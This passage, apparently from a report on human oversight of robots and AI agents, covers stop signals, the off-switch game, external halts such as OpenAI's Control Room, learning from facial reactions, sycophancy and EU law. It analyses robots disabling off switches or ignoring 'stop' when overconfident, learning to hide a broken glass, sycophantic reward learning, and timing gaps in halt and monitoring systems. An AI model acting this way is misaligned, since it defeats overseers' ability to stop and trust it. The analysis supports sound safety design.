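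Most robot standards don't deal with this problem. They assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025). Existing standards leave a gap for industrial robots that balance actively, according to ISO's proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

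ISO's draft 25785-1, *Robotics*, is meant to fill the gap, but a committee was still reviewing it in June 2026. It covers industrial settings, so it won't settle how a walking robot should stop in someone's home.

Even a robot that can't fall over may be holding something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil, which it will drop if its gripper opens when the power goes off. ISO 13850 notes that some equipment, such as the magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece in place, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. A robot's gripper also needs to keep holding its load during a stop.

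### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s and needs 0.8 seconds to recognise the word "stop". It travels 0.8 m before it begins to brake. If it then slows down at 2 m/s², it travels another 0.25 m. The total distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. The table compares this with a button that takes 0.1 seconds to act. It leaves out the time the person needs to notice the danger, which is the same in each case.

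| How the person stops the robot | Delay before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Button already under their thumb | 0.1 s | 0.35 m |
| Saying "stop" | 0.8 s | 1.05 m |
| Button two seconds' walk away | 2.1 s | 2.35 m |
| Saying "stop" again after 1.5 s because the robot missed it | 2.3 s | 2.55 m |

A spoken stop is slower and less reliable than pressing a button, so a button is much better if the person is holding it. A spoken stop is still worth having because it is much better than a button across the room. A raised palm may also be quicker than walking to a button, but only if the camera is facing the person.

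An average delay would hide the problem in the last row. If the robot misses one shout in ten, most stops will take about a metre, but one in ten will take at least two and a half metres. A designer who uses the average to set a safe distance will make it too short.

Slowing the robot down helps more than speeding up the recogniser. At 0.25 m/s, the robot would stop within 22 cm of the start of the word, with the same 0.8-second delay. It could move at up to about 0.53 m/s and still stop within half a metre.

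The robot could also react before it is sure what it heard. If it began slowing to half speed 0.2 seconds after a sudden loud voice, then braked fully once it recognised the word, it would stop after about 63 cm instead of 1.05 m. If the voice turned out to be someone cheering at a football match, the robot would speed up again and lose less than a second.

### Why "stop" needs less evidence than "go"

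A robot should stop on much weaker evidence than it needs to start moving, because the two mistakes have different costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real stop and *F* the cost of a needless one. If the robot believes with probability *p* that someone wants it to stop, stopping is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a real stop signal is 50 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the robot should stop whenever the probability that someone has signaled a stop is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should be about 98% sure of a "go" signal before it moves if starting when nobody asked is 50 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily.

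The low threshold also lets the robot treat more words and gestures as stop signals. In an emergency, people may shout "no", "wait" or just "hey!". An open palm should also halt a moving shelf, even though it had four meanings in the robotic-wall study, because one of them was "stop".

False stops add up when a robot hears far more ordinary speech than orders to stop. Suppose it hears 2,000 sentences a day, two of which are real stop orders. With a strict threshold, it catches 90% of the real orders and stops needlessly about once a day. With a looser one, it catches 99% but stops needlessly about ten times a day. The looser threshold therefore catches 0.18 more real orders a day and adds nine false stops, or about 50 more false stops for each additional real order it catches. That is probably worthwhile when the robot is chopping vegetables beside a child, but not when it is folding towels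 alone.

A needless stop can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard because a pedestrian waved to a friend may be hit from behind. In a home, the greater danger may be that the owner gets annoyed and turns off the spoken stop, so the robot no longer responds when someone shouts for it to stop.

One way to make false stops less disruptive is to give the spoken stop word and the stop button different effects. The word could trigger a category 2 pause, with the power on and the robot still holding whatever it was carrying. The person could then end the pause with a tap. The button would trigger a full emergency stop that needs a manual reset. Because a pause causes little disruption, the designer can set a low threshold for detecting the word without driving people to switch the feature off. The pause should still last until someone ends it, just as a car stopped by a traffic officer should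 stay stopped when a passing bus hides the officer.

### The off-switch game

A robot that recognises "stop" perfectly still has to obey it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this choice as a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch.
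2. It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off.

The action has value *U* for the person, which may be negative, and switching off has value 0. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what *U* is. The person can't write down their preferences in full but can judge the proposed action, at least roughly. The robot loses nothing by waiting, and the person's decision is its only new source of information about *U*.

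The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets an action of value *U* go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly. If the robot's belief also allows for the action being either good or bad, Δ is positive and the robot strictly prefers to wait. This is because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm, which the robot also aims to avoid.

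Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits for a verdict that it reads perfectly, it avoids the harmful cases and the average rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. The off switch therefore adds 6 to the robot's expected value, so the robot has no reason to disable it.

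Now suppose the verdict comes by voice or gesture, and the robot misreads it with probability *e*, taking "stop" for "go" as often as "go" for "stop". It then loses some of the good outcomes and lets through some of the bad ones:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

Waiting is worth less than acting at once when *e* is above 6/13, or about 46%. That may sound reassuring, since a channel with that error rate is barely better than a coin toss. But the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good:

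| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect verdict | Error rate above which waiting doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

A robot that is 95% sure its action is harmless, but misreads one human verdict in ten, would calculate that it does better to ignore people. Hearing "stop" would raise the chance of harm from 5% to 32%, but going ahead would still have a slightly positive expected value, so the robot would carry on even though it had understood the word and taken it into account. A robot that heeds people only because their signals inform it has less reason to heed a noisy channel, and speech and gesture are noisier than a button.

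Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study mistakes by the person rather than the microphone, and they assume the person is noisily rational, so mistakes are rare when much is at stake. In the example, such a person might block the good action 12% of the time but let the harmful one through only 2% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 6.1. With a microphone that gets 12% of verdicts wrong regardless of the stakes, waiting is worth only 5.4. Noise in the channel can therefore weaken the incentive to wait more than the same rate of needless blocking by the person.

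When the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the value of the action (π′ is the slope of π). In the second term, P(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. This term is the robot's expected loss if it were switched off at random.

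A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot less certain about what people want. But in the simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified produced less value for people, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A robot that is very certain about what an irrational person wants has little reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

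### Objections, and a stop that binds

The game depends on people being fairly good judges. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't tell whether the car is doing it correctly. In the game, the car should therefore ignore the toddler. But a robot could reason in the same way about a tired adult, or about anyone whose orders often seem wrong to it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that in its model, which also allows for people with limited rationality, the person has no incentive to lie to the robot. However, an honest person can still judge badly or fail to make themselves heard.

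A wrong prior is a more serious problem. The robot calculates the value of waiting from its own belief about the action, so if that belief is badly wrong, the calculation is too. A robot that assigns zero probability to harm calculates no benefit from an off switch, and it will disable the switch if it thinks the person might press it by mistake. The incentive to keep the switch then fails when people most need it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and leave errors in the robot's model to future work. They also note that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, gather that information and only then decide whether to act.

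The usual reply is that the robot should obey a stop whatever it infers. Suppose the robot believes its action is 95% likely to be good and misreads one verdict in ten. If the belief is right, always waiting for the verdict and following it as the robot reads it gives an average of 8.45, which is 0.05 less than acting at once. If the true probability is 70%, this rule gives 5.7 instead of 1, a gain of 4.7. A designer who thinks there is even a 2% chance that the robot is this overconfident should prefer the rule.

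The rule has drawbacks. A robot that is pulling a child away from a fire would halt if a confused onlooker shouted at it. And if the rule covered everyone, the toddler could stop the car. But designers can decide in advance who can reach the switch, as they put factory buttons where a passer-by won't lean on them. This is safer than having the robot judge, in the middle of a dispute, whether the person objecting is rational enough to be obeyed. Milli and colleagues' argument for sometimes departing from orders is more convincing when the order is to make the wrong tea than when it is to stop.

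A binding stop should let a machine act first when freezing on the spot would be dangerous. A robot holding a hot pan could put it down on the nearest clear surface, and a car could leave a level crossing. The designer should list these exceptions before the machine goes into use, because a machine that could add its own could describe almost anything as a safer way to stop.

### Putting the stop outside the model

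Writing "always obey a stop" into a model's instructions doesn't guarantee that it will stop. A vision-language-action model might obey "stop" but not "hold it", just as the one in Cui's test responded to "stove" but almost never to "hot plate". Testing can find some of these failures, but it can't cover every phrase in every setting.

The alternative is to enforce the stop with a separate device or program between the model and the motors, which passes on the model's movement commands only while no stop is in force. The stop then doesn't depend on the model interpreting the word correctly or complying with it. An investigator can also check this part alone, since it may be a few hundred lines of code or a simple circuit.

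A spoken stop can work this way too. A small recogniser that knows only a few words could listen on its own microphone and send a recognised stop command straight to the motor controller, so nothing would weigh the command against the robot's other goals. The recogniser would still miss some shouts, so the robot would also need a button.

The weakness of an outside stop is that it has little information about the robot's situation. A circuit that cuts the power would do so even if the robot were halfway down a flight of stairs. One compromise is for the outside part to command a controlled stop and then monitor the robot's speed. If the speed hasn't dropped within, say, half a second, the outside part could apply the brakes itself. This arrangement is fairly easy to build for a wheeled robot, but a walking robot still needs working balance software to get down safely.

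The outside part also has to fail safely. If it sends a signal only when it wants the robot to stop, a broken wire will leave the robot running and nobody will be able to stop it. The robot should instead need a permission signal many times a second and stop when the signal is missing. A broken wire then causes a needless stop, and someone will notice and repair the wire.

In the off-switch game, an external stop removes the robot's option to disable the switch, provided the robot can't access the stop's wiring or code. The robot can still act before anyone notices, or stand between a person and the button.

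### OpenAI's central halt for AI agents

OpenAI uses an outside stop for models in its research systems. *Control Room* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that tracks jobs using the company's models, including training, tests and work by agents, and can halt them. The system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the same month, covers the company's wider precautions from training to release.

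凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
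4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

These steps work whether or not the model agrees with the order. The model can't argue that the order was a mistake and carry on, because it stops producing text. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permission checks are stored temporarily in a cache, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

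Control Room also fails safely. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This resembles the robot's permission signal, but is easier to apply to a language model, which can't fall and hurt someone when paused. However, one fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

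A 35-second halt would be too slow for a robot, which could travel 35 m in that time at walking pace. Whether it is fast enough for an agent depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that runs a command every second could run 35 more after the decision to stop it, enough to delete a folder or send a batch of emails. Refusing further output doesn't recall those emails, and a program the agent has already started may keep running. An agent's access therefore matters as much as the speed of the halt. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

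The 35 seconds also start only when a person or the monitoring system triggers the halt, and noticing the problem can take far longer. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and that staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a possible breach within 30 minutes. If the two periods ran one after the other, an agent could have an hour before the halt began. Faster detection could then make a much bigger difference than shortening the halt from 35 seconds to one. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

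Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, not an agent that someone uses at home to sort their emails. If that person types "stop" into the conversation, the model has to read and interpret the message, possibly after finishing its current command. A separate stop button can work without the model, but it should also end any programs the agent has started and withdraw its access to the email account, as well as cut off its text.

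## Learning from people's reactions

People often react to a robot's mistake before they say anything or reach for a button. Someone who sees the robot's hand close on the wrong jar may frown, glance at the right jar or step back. Unlike the glances discussed earlier, these implicit cues come after an action, so they are evidence of whether the action was right.

A robot can use a person's reaction, such as a frown, to catch an error immediately, by pausing or asking what is wrong. It can also learn from the reaction, by treating it as negative feedback on whatever it just did. If the robot misreads a frown and pauses, the person sees the pause and loses a few seconds. But if it learns from the misread frown, nobody sees the change, and the robot may repeat the resulting mistake for months.

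### Correcting a robot with brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce an *error-related potential*, a brief change in voltage that electroencephalography (EEG) can detect using electrodes on the scalp. The signal usually appears within half a second, even when someone else made the mistake.

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, used EEG signals to control the robot Baxter. A person wearing 48 electrodes sat half a metre from the robot, and a light showed them which of two targets was correct. Baxter moved its arm sideways towards one target. Software recorded the person's brain activity for 0.8 seconds and classified it within 0.03 seconds. If the software detected an error signal, Baxter switched to the other target.

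Twelve people took part, but only five controlled the robot live, and the researchers excluded one of those because he had been meditating. In a later analysis of the other four people's recordings, the classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. It did worse during the live sessions, when it had less data to learn from.

Baxter chose its first target at random, with a 70% chance of being right, so it would have done better to ignore the brain signals than to follow a classifier that was right 64% of the time. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had tuned the classifier to catch errors, even if that meant more false alarms, because a missed error could injure someone. That tuning makes sense if the robot responds by pausing, but here a false alarm sent it to the wrong target.

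More promisingly, when Baxter misread the person's brain signal and visibly did the wrong thing, the person's brain produced another error signal, about twice as strong. In the later analysis, a classifier for these second signals was right 74% of the time, and 87% when Baxter had started towards the correct target. So a robot might do better if it showed how it had interpreted a reaction, then checked for another one before continuing.

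### Reading faces

Cameras are more practical than electrode caps. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program could learn a task from people's faces. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, but nobody asked them to teach the program.

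The researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from a viewer's face and head movements, which of the three scores the taxi had just received. The network had no view of the taxi. A program then combined the network's estimates over many events to work out what each kind of object was worth.

Suppose the taxi hits a parked car, and the network gives a 60% probability to −5, 30% to −1 and 10% to +6. If the program first treated all the possible scores for a parked car as equally likely, it now gives −5 a probability of 60%. A second, identical reaction raises this to 78% and a third to 89%. Weak evidence can add up if the reactions are independent and all refer to the same thing.

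In live tests with ten new people, the taxi earned more in nine sessions than a taxi driving at random. In seven, the program ended up favouring scores that would lead to the best driving. The result shows that the method can work with unfamiliar faces, though beating random driving is an easy test.

Cui and colleagues also used the network to rank recordings of a robot sorting rubbish, based on the reactions of 14 of the original viewers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the ranking combining the viewers' reactions scored 0.70. But a household robot would usually have only one or two faces to learn from. The viewers also had nothing to do except watch, whereas people at home are often busy with something else.

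Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, used faces and speech to catch errors during a task. Their robot arm helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. It worked as follows:

1. Software looked for changes in facial expression and for remarks that might be reactions to an error.
2. It ignored a reaction unless the robot was moving or had moved within the past three seconds.
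3. If the reaction passed this check, the robot paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"
4. If the person said that nothing was wrong, the software temporarily required stronger evidence from their face.

In a study with 28 people, this system detected errors faster than one that waited for people to report them, and people preferred it. The robot asks a question instead of acting on a frown alone, which protects people when it misreads their expressions.

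The researchers had the robot avoid asking directly whether it had made a mistake, so that people wouldn't see it as error-prone. But this also hides why the robot paused. Saying "I stopped because you looked surprised" would let people correct the robot's inference and remind them that it was watching their faces.

### A coffee robot in a university hallway

People react to robot errors outside the laboratory too. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter watching. The robot made some planned mistakes, such as failing to put a cup under the machine, and some unplanned ones. The study covers 49 people in 39 interactions, 13 of which involved groups. They experienced 43 errors and visibly reacted to 42 of them.

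That 98% comes from two people who watched the videos, marked the errors and looked for reactions. It is not a detection rate, because the researchers didn't run a detector. A robot has to start from a reaction and infer a possible error, and many of the same reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong.

| Reaction | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions where it occurred apart from errors |
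|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because a first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds on average, while an interaction lasted more than five minutes. People therefore had much more time to smile at other things. If those other smiles came singly and at random, about 3% of ten-second periods without an error would contain one. Over the 211 minutes of recordings, that would be about 37 smiles, compared with 26 after errors. A robot that took every smile as a sign of an error would then be correct about 41% of the time, and less often if people smiled repeatedly.

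Grimaces are more specific but followed only about one error in five. Physical help was the clearest common sign, but by the time a person helps, they may have put a hand near the moving robot arm. The coffee robot had a separate camera system that paused the arm when it detected a hand in the way.

Slow reactions make detection even harder. People took 19 seconds on average to react after an error first became noticeable, although a few very late reactions probably raised that average. By then the robot may have moved on to another step, and it could attribute the error to the wrong action. The three-second check in the laboratory system would not prevent this, because the robot would still be moving.

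A reaction also depends on what happened before. Three of the seven people who came back reacted when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong, in one case with a smile and a thumbs up. A robot that processes only the last few seconds can't distinguish a smile of relief from a smile at its clumsiness. *REACT* (2024), which presents two datasets of reactions to robots, also reports preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction matters.

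Groups said something informative about 96% of the robot's errors, compared with 15% for people on their own, but they also produced about 40 times as many irrelevant sentences per minute. A robot might learn more from a remark such as "he dropped the K cup" than from anyone's face, but it would have to record people's conversations with each other to hear it.

### When people don't react

People react much less to some mistakes than to a dropped coffee capsule. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people in 240 conversations with a robot that talked them through recipes. The researchers had the robot interrupt, say too much, say too little or make irrelevant remarks. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

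The researchers trained a model to detect these mistakes from people's faces, but it did barely better than chance. Human raters who watched the videos caught only about half of the planned mistakes. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a mistake without showing it to the robot. Politeness may be one reason. Another may be that people had a button for reporting mistakes, so they had less need to react visibly.

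Better sensors can help with faint expressions. *Why the face?* (2025) found that models trained on 3D reconstructions of people's faces detected errors 12–15% more accurately than models trained on ordinary video frames, although the system needed a calibration round first. But no sensor can detect a reaction that someone doesn't have or successfully hides.

This is a serious problem for a robot that treats silence as approval. Suppose it puts sharp knives in the rack with their points up. Its owner is watching a third of the time and visibly reacts to half the mistakes they see, so they react to only one mistake in six. There is a 40% chance that five mistakes in a row will draw no reaction.

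If the robot starts with an estimate of 50% that the owner dislikes this arrangement, five silences should lower it to 29%. But if the robot wrongly assumes that the owner would react to nine mistakes out of ten, the estimate falls to about 0.001%, and it will take many frowns to raise it again. A robot should therefore count silence as evidence only when it knows the person was watching, and should give it little weight even then.

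Silence also affects whose preferences the robot learns. If one member of a household grimaces at everything and another is always polite, the robot will adapt to the first, even though nobody gave that person more authority. Cui and colleagues also warn that a model may work badly for groups poorly represented in its training data.

### Rewarding a robot for smiles

A robot that learns from people's reactions can end up trying to produce those reactions. Cui and colleagues describe earlier work by Zadok and colleagues, who predicted when people would smile during a task and steered a learning program towards those moments, which improved its exploration. But if smiles became the main measure of success, the coffee robot might learn to drop capsules, because people smiled at most of its errors.

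It could also learn to hide mistakes. Suppose the robot loses 1 point each time its owner frowns, and it has just broken a glass. If it tells the owner, the owner frowns and it loses the point. If it pushes the pieces under a cupboard and the owner finds them one time in ten, it loses 0.1 points on average. The robot can learn this without intending to deceive, because hiding the glass gets a better score.

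People can also react badly to useful actions. Some people in the hallway thought the coffee robot had made a mistake when it took two cups, but it was designed to do this so that the filled cup wouldn't be too hot to hold. If it had learned from their reactions, it might have stopped using the second cup. A care robot could likewise learn to stop reminding someone to take their medicine because the reminders annoy them.

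People may start to perform once they know the robot learns from their faces. Someone could frown on purpose to make it work faster, and the frown would become an explicit command. Cui and colleagues warn that such manipulation could harm others, for example when a hospital robot has to move through busy corridors.

A safer design would use reactions to find possible mistakes, then confirm them before learning anything. The robot could ask "Should I put the knives in point down from now on?" and save the answer as a rule the owner can read and delete. Where possible, it should also check that it did the job properly, for example that the glass is intact. The owner should be able to trace any permanent change to the person whose reaction prompted it.

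### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of a system learning too much from approval is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in the chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

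OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

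A small change in the weight given to approval can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while one that agrees with the user scores 0.7 and 0.9. The correction scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.76, if approval makes up 30% of the total, but the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.79 to 0.73, if approval makes up 45%.

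OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the update's results on the standard tests looked good. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user response. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

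User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the trial with users was unlikely to reveal that approval was misleading. A robot maker would have the same problem if it trained a robot on smiles and then judged it by customer satisfaction. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Facial expressions are also short-term feedback, because they show how someone feels now. A customer may smile at a badly packed box because it hasn't fallen apart yet.

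The comparison with robots has limits. A thumbs-up is deliberate and applies to a particular answer, whereas a person who smiles near a robot may be reacting to something on their phone. Ratings are therefore a clearer signal than facial expressions, and they still caused problems. However, a robot's work is often easier to check independently. A camera can show whether a cup is in the right cupboard, but it is much harder to measure whether advice was good for someone.

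Recovery would also be harder. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because many people were using the same model, and restored the old version in about 24 hours. If each household robot learned separately from its owner, the manufacturer might never notice that one had started hiding broken glass. Restoring that robot's old software also wouldn't undo an injury.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful and says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. One compromise for robots would be to treat bad reactions as a reason to investigate and give good ones little or no weight in training.

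### Watching co-workers' faces under EU law

A robot that reads faces also collects information about how people feel, which they may not want their employer to have. Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

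The law's stated reasons include doubts about whether the technology works, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The smiles in the hallway support that concern. The law is also meant to protect workers and students, who may find it hard to refuse monitoring.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Under this interpretation, concluding that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting a smile does not. Factories and warehouses count as workplaces. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, including facial expressions, posture and EEG recordings, so using an electrode cap instead of a camera wouldn't avoid it.

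The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, not to property, and an employer must check whether a less intrusive method would work. The guidelines would allow an employer to measure stress or poor concentration where these pose a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines. The employer could not use the data to judge anyone's performance.

Applied to a robot that works beside people in a factory, the guidelines suggest roughly the following:

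| What the robot does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Detects a frown without inferring an emotion or intention | Allowed under this ban |
| Detects that a worker is tired | Allowed under this ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Pauses a dangerous arm when a worker looks frightened | Possibly allowed for safety, if no less intrusive method would do |
| Learns from workers' faces which way of packing they prefer | Probably banned |
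| Tells a manager which workers seem annoyed | Banned |

A robot that uses a frown only to detect its own errors is a harder case. Its developer could argue that the software goes straight from facial movements to "possible error" without inferring an emotion. But the AI Act's examples of emotions include surprise and satisfaction, and the guidelines warn against getting around the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. An ordinary light barrier might protect workers from the arm without filming their faces, which would weaken the case for a safety exception.

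Lawyers also disagree about the scope of the ban. The Commission includes systems that infer intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. This matters for a packing robot, whose main purpose is to pack boxes.

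The ban doesn't cover a family using a robot at home, but the home may count as a workplace when a carer visits, because the guidelines define workplaces broadly enough to include temporary and mobile sites. The guidelines exempt some systems that pick up employees' emotions incidentally, such as care robots used in medicine, if the employer makes sure this doesn't harm the employees. It is uncertain whether a household robot would qualify.

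Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools counts as high-risk under the AI Act. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which explains why the Act was amended in 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main requirements on such systems. The recitals describe new bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but mention no change to the ban on inferring emotions.

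For AI agents without bodies, whether the ban applies depends on what data the agent analyses. The ban doesn't cover an office agent that infers an employee is annoyed from the words in her message, because the text isn't biometric data. It does apply if the agent infers this from the way she types.

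## Testing whether people can still direct and stop the system

People can feel in control of a robot that misreads them. Everyone who steered the helium blimp was confident that it understood them, although it sometimes failed. Testers therefore have to measure whether people can direct the robot, tell what it is about to do, stop it, and trace whose signal it acted on, not just ask whether they were satisfied.

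### Measuring the four parts of oversight

Testers should measure the share of commands that the robot carries out as the person meant them, but count harmful misreadings separately, since the more dangerous robot can have the higher share. Suppose one robot gets 950 of 1,000 commands right, and all 50 mistakes involve fetching the wrong mug. Another gets 980 right, but 10 of its 20 mistakes involve lighting the wrong burner. Testers should define harmful misreadings before the trials begin and classify each mistake by what it could have caused, because lighting the wrong burner is dangerous even if nothing is on it. They should also count the robot's questions, because a robot can avoid mistakes by asking about everything.

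Systems sometimes act when nobody has given a command. Testers should count these false activations per hour of ordinary life, with people cooking, talking and watching television nearby. A percentage can mislead because a detector with a small error rate can still respond wrongly every few minutes. Testers should also report missed commands at the same settings, because a developer can reduce false activations by making the detector stricter, which may cause it to miss more real commands.

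Testers can check whether people know what the robot is about to do by pausing it shortly before it acts and asking an onlooker what it will do next. *That and There* (2019) offers a partial model. It collected more than 7,000 judgements from crowd workers who watched animations of robot arms pointing. The workers usually understood which object the robot meant even when it pointed loosely, but the robot had to point more carefully to indicate a place. An oversight test would instead ask about the robot's next action.

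The onlooker test has to include trials in which the robot is about to make a mistake. Suppose it misreads one command in ten. An onlooker who hears each command and always predicts that the robot will carry it out correctly will be right 90% of the time without ever foreseeing a mistake. A better measure is the share of misreadings that onlookers spot in time to stop the robot.

When testing stop signals, testers should measure how many the robot misses and how far it travels after the person starts to speak or move. A stop that comes too late should count as a miss. Testers should also vary the words, the noise and the robot's task, because a robot may respond to "stop" in a quiet room but miss "wait!" over the sound of its own motors.

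Testers could check the log by staging a session in which two people point at different objects, a television is on, and one person overrules another. Investigators who weren't there would then use only the log to work out whose signal led to each action, and the testers would check the answers against a video of the session. Blaming the wrong person is worse than answering "unknown", so the testers should count the two separately.

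### Scoring the robot's confidence

A robot can ask for help at the right moments only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the robot is right. Suppose two robots each choose between honey and jam ten times, and each is right seven times. The first always gives its choice a 70% probability of being right, and the second always gives 99%. The first is calibrated, while the second is overconfident even though it is just as accurate.

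Two common scores show the difference, and lower is better for both. To compute the *Brier score*, the tester takes the gap between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the other), squares the gaps and adds them. When the cautious robot is right, its score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The *negative log-likelihood* is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the robot gave to the right option.

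| | Cautious robot (70%) | Overconfident robot (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Brier score when right | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| Brier score when wrong | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| Average Brier score | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Negative log-likelihood when right | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Negative log-likelihood when wrong | 1.20 | 4.61 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.61 | 1.39 |

The Brier score for one choice can't exceed 2, but the negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. If the overconfident robot assigned 99.99% probability to each of its choices, its average Brier score would hardly change (0.60), but its average negative log-likelihood would double to 2.76. The negative log-likelihood is therefore better at exposing rare, extremely confident mistakes, although a single one can dominate the average.

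The difference affects whether the robot asks. In the earlier example, a mistake carries a penalty of 5 and a question a penalty of 0.2, so a robot should act without asking only if it is more than 97% sure. The cautious robot would ask every time, while the overconfident one would never ask and would be wrong three times in ten.

In Lu and colleagues' tests of MIGU, the version that used distance from the pointing line was far more accurate than pointing alone, but its negative log-likelihood was worse, at 2.91 compared with 1.37. These scores correspond to geometric average probabilities for the right target of about 5% and 25%. The Brier score was better for the more accurate version, at 0.40 compared with 0.49. One likely explanation is that this version was usually right but sometimes gave the right target almost no chance.

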